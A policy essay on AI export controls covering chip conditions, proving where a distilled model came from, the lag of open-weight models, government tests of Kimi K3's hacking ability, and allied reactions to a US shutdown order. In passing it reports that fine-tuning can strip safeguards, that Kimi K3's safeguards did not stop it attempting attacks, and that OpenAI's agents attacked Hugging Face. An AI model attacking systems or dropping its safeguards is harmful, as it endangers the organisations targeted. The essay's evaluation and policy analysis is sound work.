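The wider access also rewarded an ally. It followed Emirati air strikes on Iran and help in intercepting missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Democrats have objected to a $500 million investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The investors included Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. If access depends partly on political loyalty, a recipient could keep every security promise and still lose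 its chips after a diplomatic dispute.

### Why proportional tracking fails for models

Because mixing uranium doesn't change the total amount, nuclear accountants can say that 60 per cent of a mixture carries a supplier's conditions. Model capabilities aren't conserved in this way, since a developer can use one "teacher" model to train ten "students" without making the teacher any less capable.

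Calculating a share for each student doesn't work either, because the result depends on what the accountant counts. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer spends 10²² operations running it to produce practice material, then 8 × 10²⁴ operations training a student. Counting only the cost of running the teacher, its share of the student is

10²² ÷ (10²² + 8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

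If the accountant counts the teacher's training instead, its share is

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁶ + 8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 93 per cent.

Neither figure measures how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. The student also contains none of the teacher's file, so comparing the files would give a share of zero.

Fine-tuning causes the opposite problem, because the altered model keeps nearly all of the original file but may be much more dangerous. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes.

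An all-or-nothing rule would be more practical. If a developer deliberately trained a model on more than a set number of a supplier's outputs, the supplier's conditions would apply to the whole model. US export law already treats some hardware this way. It normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Holland & Knight point out that companies can't use this exemption for products containing advanced chips if they have reason to know the products will go to a restricted data-centre use. For models, the difficulty is finding out whether a developer used the outputs at all.

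### Can anyone prove where a model came from?

A developer could prove how it built a model through a method called proof-of-learning, in which it saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals and records the data used between them. An inspector then repeats parts of the training and checks that the results match. Ansari considers the method unready for regulatory use. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show which text the developer used but not who or what wrote it. A developer could have another model reword the teacher model's answers and then label them as human writing.

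An investigator can also compare how two models behave. If they give the same odd answers to thousands of unusual questions, they may be related. A supplier can make this relationship easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in its model's word choices that a student model may pick up. Gomes recommends watermarks and similar "fingerprints" but doesn't test them. But unrelated models may also resemble each other because they learned from the same websites, some of which contain AI-written text.

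Suppose a similarity test correctly flags 90 per cent of derived models but also 5 per cent of unrelated ones. If 10 models out of 100 are derived, the test will flag, on average, 9 of them and 4.5 others. A third of the accused developers would be innocent, so a positive result is good enough to start an investigation but not to punish anyone.

A contract can avoid the question of shares by forbidding any training on the outputs without the supplier's consent. But it binds only the customer who signed it. That customer could sell the outputs to another developer, and the supplier might never find out. The supplier can tell from its logs that someone collected many outputs, but not what they did with them. This makes the dispute between Anthropic and Moonshot hard for outsiders to settle.

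The contract is still the best starting point, because the other methods can support it. Heavy use recorded in the logs, or a suspicious similarity between the two models, could entitle the supplier to demand training records, which an honest developer could use to clear itself. A regulator could also test what a new model can do, whatever its origin. That would catch dangerous models that were not derived from the supplier's, but it would extend the duties to models that a country had built entirely by itself. A country would have to accept these wider duties before it received anything.

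### A worked example

Suppose a country imports 10,000 H100s and gets a frontier model, which the supplier installs at a secure site there. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They could carry out 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With the supplier's consent, the country trains its own model of this size, partly on the hosted model's answers. A year later, the supplier's government changes its policy. The supplier removes its model and stops selling chips to the country, even though the country has broken no promise. No existing agreement settles what should happen next, but the purpose of each duty suggests an answer.

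| Duty | What it attaches to | After the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Allow location checks, and ask before reselling | The 10,000 chips | Survives for as long as the chips work |
| Check who rents the chips | The use of the chips | Survives for as long as the chips work |
| Secure the site, prevent copying and admit inspectors | The hosted model's weights | Lapses once inspectors confirm that the supplier has removed the file |
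| Log the questions and answers | Hosted access | Logging stops, but the country keeps old logs for a fixed period |
| Ask before training on the answers | The answers | Survives for any answers the country has saved |
| Test the new model, protect its weights and ask before publishing them | The country's own model | Survives until equally capable models are freely available |
| Declare every large training run | The whole country | Lapses, because the supplier left without a breach |

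The duties on the country's own model will be the hardest to keep in force, because the country supplied the staff, the electricity and most of the data, and it no longer gets anything from the supplier. But the model is as capable as it was when the supply ended, so publishing it is just as dangerous. The duties still need an end point, or they would pass to any model trained on this one's outputs and to every later generation. They serve little purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model.

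The country's promise to declare all its training runs is different, because the country made it in return for a continuing supply. The promise should end if the supplier chooses to withdraw. Otherwise, a supplier could make one small shipment, leave, and still hold the whole country to the promise. But if the supplier withdrew because the country broke the rules, the promise should survive, so that the country can't escape inspection by breaking them.

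Withdrawal also leaves the supplier with little left to threaten, since it has already removed the model and stopped selling chips. It would do better to withdraw in stages, for instance by suspending new chip sales while keeping the hosted model running. An outside body could also oversee the duties that survive withdrawal and ask other suppliers to refuse sales if the country ignored those duties.

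### What is the recipient owed?

A country that accepts duties lasting for years has good reason to want a reliable supply in return. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy, and that their plans for a supplier's failure hadn't covered a withdrawal ordered by a government. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access.

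The supplier can't give such a guarantee alone, because it has to obey its own government. That government would have to promise, for example, 90 days' notice before any non-emergency withdrawal. In an emergency, it could act at once but would have to give reasons within days and, where possible, suspend only the dangerous function. For chips, the government could approve replacements in advance, so that a data centre didn't slowly fail as its parts wore out.

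By this standard, the UAE's published terms offer little. The July rule sets a 30-day deadline for decisions on applications, but it doesn't guarantee that a company will receive any supply or that it will get notice before losing its approval. G42 at least knows the date its approval will end.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that any assurance about foreign AI can be fully credible, partly because the suppliers are private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. A recipient would be safer with something it already held, such as the right to keep running an older model at the secure site after the supplier left. The supplier could not then withdraw that model, so it should offer this right only for a model it could accept never getting back.

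### Should duties grow with the quantity received?

Obligations on chip recipients should grow with the number of chips they import. A university with 50 chips could send in a yearly report, while a data centre with 100,000 might need location checks and resident inspectors. Nuclear inspectors similarly visit more often where there is more material. The obligations should depend on a recipient's total imports, since it could otherwise split a large order into small ones. They should also rise gradually, or buyers will stop just below each threshold.

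Quantity matters much less for model weights, because one stolen copy is as useful as a hundred. Hosted access falls in between. Distillation usually takes many answers, so it makes sense to monitor heavy users more closely. But a single answer might help someone make a weapon, so customer checks for the most dangerous functions should apply from the first question.

The UAE has promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own, so this obligation grows with what it receives. Its published security duties, however, are the same whether G42 buys 1,000 chips or 100,000.

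## Does slowing the outflow achieve its purpose?

A delay, like the duties placed on a recipient, achieves little once people can download an equally capable model. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still well below the strongest closed American models in hacking. The order therefore did keep some hacking capability from foreign users. How much a delay withholds depends on how far the held model is ahead of the best one people can get elsewhere.

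### How far behind are open-weight models?

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

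The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up even if it is probably still slightly worse. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that private testers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

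The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

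Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that China's lag behind the US in AI has nearly disappeared. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as writing that Moonshot's Kimi K3 overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap. In a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 came behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

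### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined its hacking ability and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided not to publish the weights.

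ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each one into a working attack. At the final stage, it can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the strongest American models reached for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

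The other test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs.

The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in. They called their results preliminary, partly because they had estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

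The comparison may also understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't switch off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

The testers had no power over Moonshot, which later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

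The gap in a particular skill can be much larger than the average gap. In July, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 could finish an attack on V8, so a limit on that ability alone would have withheld something the leading open-weight models couldn't do. That advantage may not have lasted long. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, so the result isn't directly comparable with ExploitBench.

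### How many points does a delay withhold?

A simple calculation shows how open-weight models limit the value of a delay. It is illustrative and assumes that the best score on Epoch AI's index rises steadily by 14 points a year, close to its recent rate. A 30-day hold then keeps customers

14 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.2 points

behind the newest model. A 12-month hold would keep them 14 points behind if they had no alternative. But customers who can switch to an open-weight model never fall further behind than that model, so the amount withheld is the smaller of two numbers:

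- 14 × the length of the hold in years
- the gap between the newest model and the best open-weight one.

At 14 points a year, a four-month lag equals about 4.7 points (14 × 4 ÷ 12). Epoch AI directly measured a gap of 8 points, which is larger mostly because its four-month figure counts near misses as catching up. The table uses both point values.

| Length of hold | No alternative | Open-weight model 4.7 points behind | Open-weight model 8 points behind |
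|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 4.7 | 7 |
| 12 months | 14 | 4.7 | 8 |

A short hold has little value, but open-weight models don't reduce it, because they lag by more than the length of the hold. If the gap is 8 points, extending a hold beyond about seven months withholds no additional capability from anyone who can run the best open-weight model.

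Points on a general index don't measure danger, and progress isn't steady. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. A hold that begins just after a jump could keep back much more capability than the table indicates.

### What if rivals learn from the held model?

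The table's figures are based on open-weight models improving at the same speed during a hold. Their progress might slow if their developers depend on distilling the newest American models. Suppose a 12-month hold halved that progress, from 14 points a year to 7, while the best American models kept improving inside their companies. A gap of 8 points would grow to 8 + 7 = 15, and the hold would keep back the full 14 points.

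Nobody has measured how much progress depends on distillation, but the AI Futures Project thinks a lot of it does. It puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. That implies that Chinese developers would work at one-third to two-thirds of their current speed without new American models and methods to copy. The estimate is a judgement, and it assumes that American development stops. If only releases were held back, American companies would keep making discoveries that rivals could still learn about.

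Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. A hosted model that refuses to write attacks gives a student model few examples to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models already slow the spread of hacking ability, even when they can't fully prevent distillation. But Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

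Delaying a model's release does not protect it from theft. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government. A government that stole a model during the delay would have it before law-abiding customers did. The group argues that slowing development while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing ahead, because rivals would steal less. The equivalent for a delayed release is to secure the model's weights before restricting customers' access.

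### What have the chip controls done?

Chip controls are meant to slow rivals for longer than a hold on one model can. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in 2025 and China about 15 per cent, according to figures Gomes cites. Those figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling also adds to China's supply, but nobody knows by how much. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or about 5 per cent of Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate of 100,000 smuggled H100s. Their estimates range up to ten times that total because successful smugglers leave few records.

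Legally rented foreign compute may matter more to the leading developers. The best 2026 indication is one unnamed source's claim that if Moonshot lost all of its rented foreign compute, the time between its major releases would at least double. The November rule hasn't yet tested this, because existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence.

Chinese developers have also learned to train capable models with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If the estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the training compute.

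Critics can cite this as evidence that the controls failed, and supporters can reply that Moonshot would have built something better with eleven times the compute. Both could be partly right. Scarcity gives developers a reason to find methods that need less compute, and distillation lets them avoid some of OpenAI's costs. Nobody can say how much of the present gap the controls created without knowing what Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips.

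### Defenders lose access too

A delay of a few weeks can be enough if its purpose is to give software makers time to fix their products. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A 30-day hold on a model's public release extends this time only if the developer of an open-weight copy needs that release to learn from. In that case, if the copy appears four to seven months after the release, defenders have five to eight months to prepare.

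The time gained by a delay helps only defenders who have the model. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and the flaw was fixed before they could use it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM survey in which organisations that extensively used AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per data breach on average. A limit that applies equally to everyone removes these benefits. For two weeks in June, the US order cut off even the partners Anthropic had chosen to use Mythos 5 for defence.

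Criminals could use GLM-5.2. They don't need the best model if a cheaper one can attack a badly protected network, and they can try many targets until one attack succeeds. A defender has to find the weakness first and get the fix to every user. The Firefox attacks exploited flaws whose fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached every user. In that case, sending out updates faster would help more than withholding a better model.

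Staged access reduces the harm by giving defenders the model first, but those defenders are usually large companies and agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about smaller organisations with old systems and little money, which face better-equipped attackers but can't make use of the new defences. A local hospital benefits when Microsoft uses a restricted model to fix Windows, but it gets no such help with the specialised software that only a few hospitals use.

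Open-weight models can help such defenders, since nobody can withdraw them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, The Decoder reported. A ban on publishing weights would take this option away from defenders as well, so a particular model has to be dangerous enough to justify a ban.

### GPS and Galileo

Customers who fear losing access may build a substitute, as Europe did with satellite navigation. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres while American forces had an accurate signal. President Clinton ended the practice, but the government could still deny the service in a crisis.

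European governments approved their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002, although the US Defense Department had urged them not to. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the civilian signal. This was a stronger assurance than a promise not to degrade it, but Europe was already committed to Galileo, which began offering services in December 2016. Russia also revived its GLONASS system, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

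One lesson drawn from GPS is that the possibility of being cut off was enough to make even allies pay for their own system. Europe had other reasons too, including work for its space industry, so fear of losing access doesn't explain the whole cost. Still, the United States lost influence it couldn't recover, because a country with its own satellites has much less to fear from being cut off.

### Allies after the June shutdown

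With AI, the United States withdrew a service rather than only threatening to. The June order at first made no exception for allies, so their government users lost access to both Anthropic models along with everyone else. The French president warned against relying on such models, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe a wider rush to find other suppliers. The shutdown was too short to show how many customers would leave permanently.

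Europe would find it harder to repeat Galileo with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such models. They recommend that smaller countries pool resources with their neighbours and run open-weight models on their own computers as insurance.

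That last option is much faster than building satellites. Galileo took 14 years from approval to its first services, while a company with enough chips can download a model and start using it within days. It can also be cheaper. UK AISI calculated that one attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

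The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American limit meant to protect the lead over China could send allied customers to Chinese developers. Those customers would then depend on China instead of the United States, and China could stop its companies from publishing future models. But they could keep using the models they had already downloaded, which Anthropic's customers couldn't do in June.

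### When limits on open weights can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is before publication, when a government can stop a developer in its jurisdiction from releasing a model. A ban achieves most when the model has a dangerous ability that no available model has. If an equally capable model is already online, a ban mainly harms the developer and its customers. The encryption controls lost much of their purpose in the same way, once strong programs were freely available abroad. A regulator would therefore have to compare each model with what people can already download, and repeat the comparison every few months.

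Chips offer another opportunity after publication. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, or at least 18 chips.

Few individuals own that many chips, so most would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could check who they were and look for signs of an attack. A government or a large criminal group could buy the chips instead, so this limit mainly affects people with less money. It also doesn't last long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models within a year or less. Gomes adds that free programs now make it easy to run such models at home, where no cloud company can see how people use them.

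Controls on hosted models can also slow the development of the next open-weight model. A developer that blocks suspected distillation, or limits its most dangerous functions to vetted customers, gives rivals less to copy. This works only if other leading companies do the same, because a rival can distil from whichever model is easiest to access.

Slowing the outflow would have the largest effect if both the United States and China did it. In the earlier calculation, a 12-month hold loses up to two-thirds of its value because people can download a nearly equal model. If Chinese developers also waited 12 months before publishing, the hold would regain most of that value. Woodward and Rogoyski think China might restrict its models if, for example, someone used one to attack Chinese interests. China has less reason to do so while its companies can win customers by publishing weights that people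 use when American limits deny them American models.
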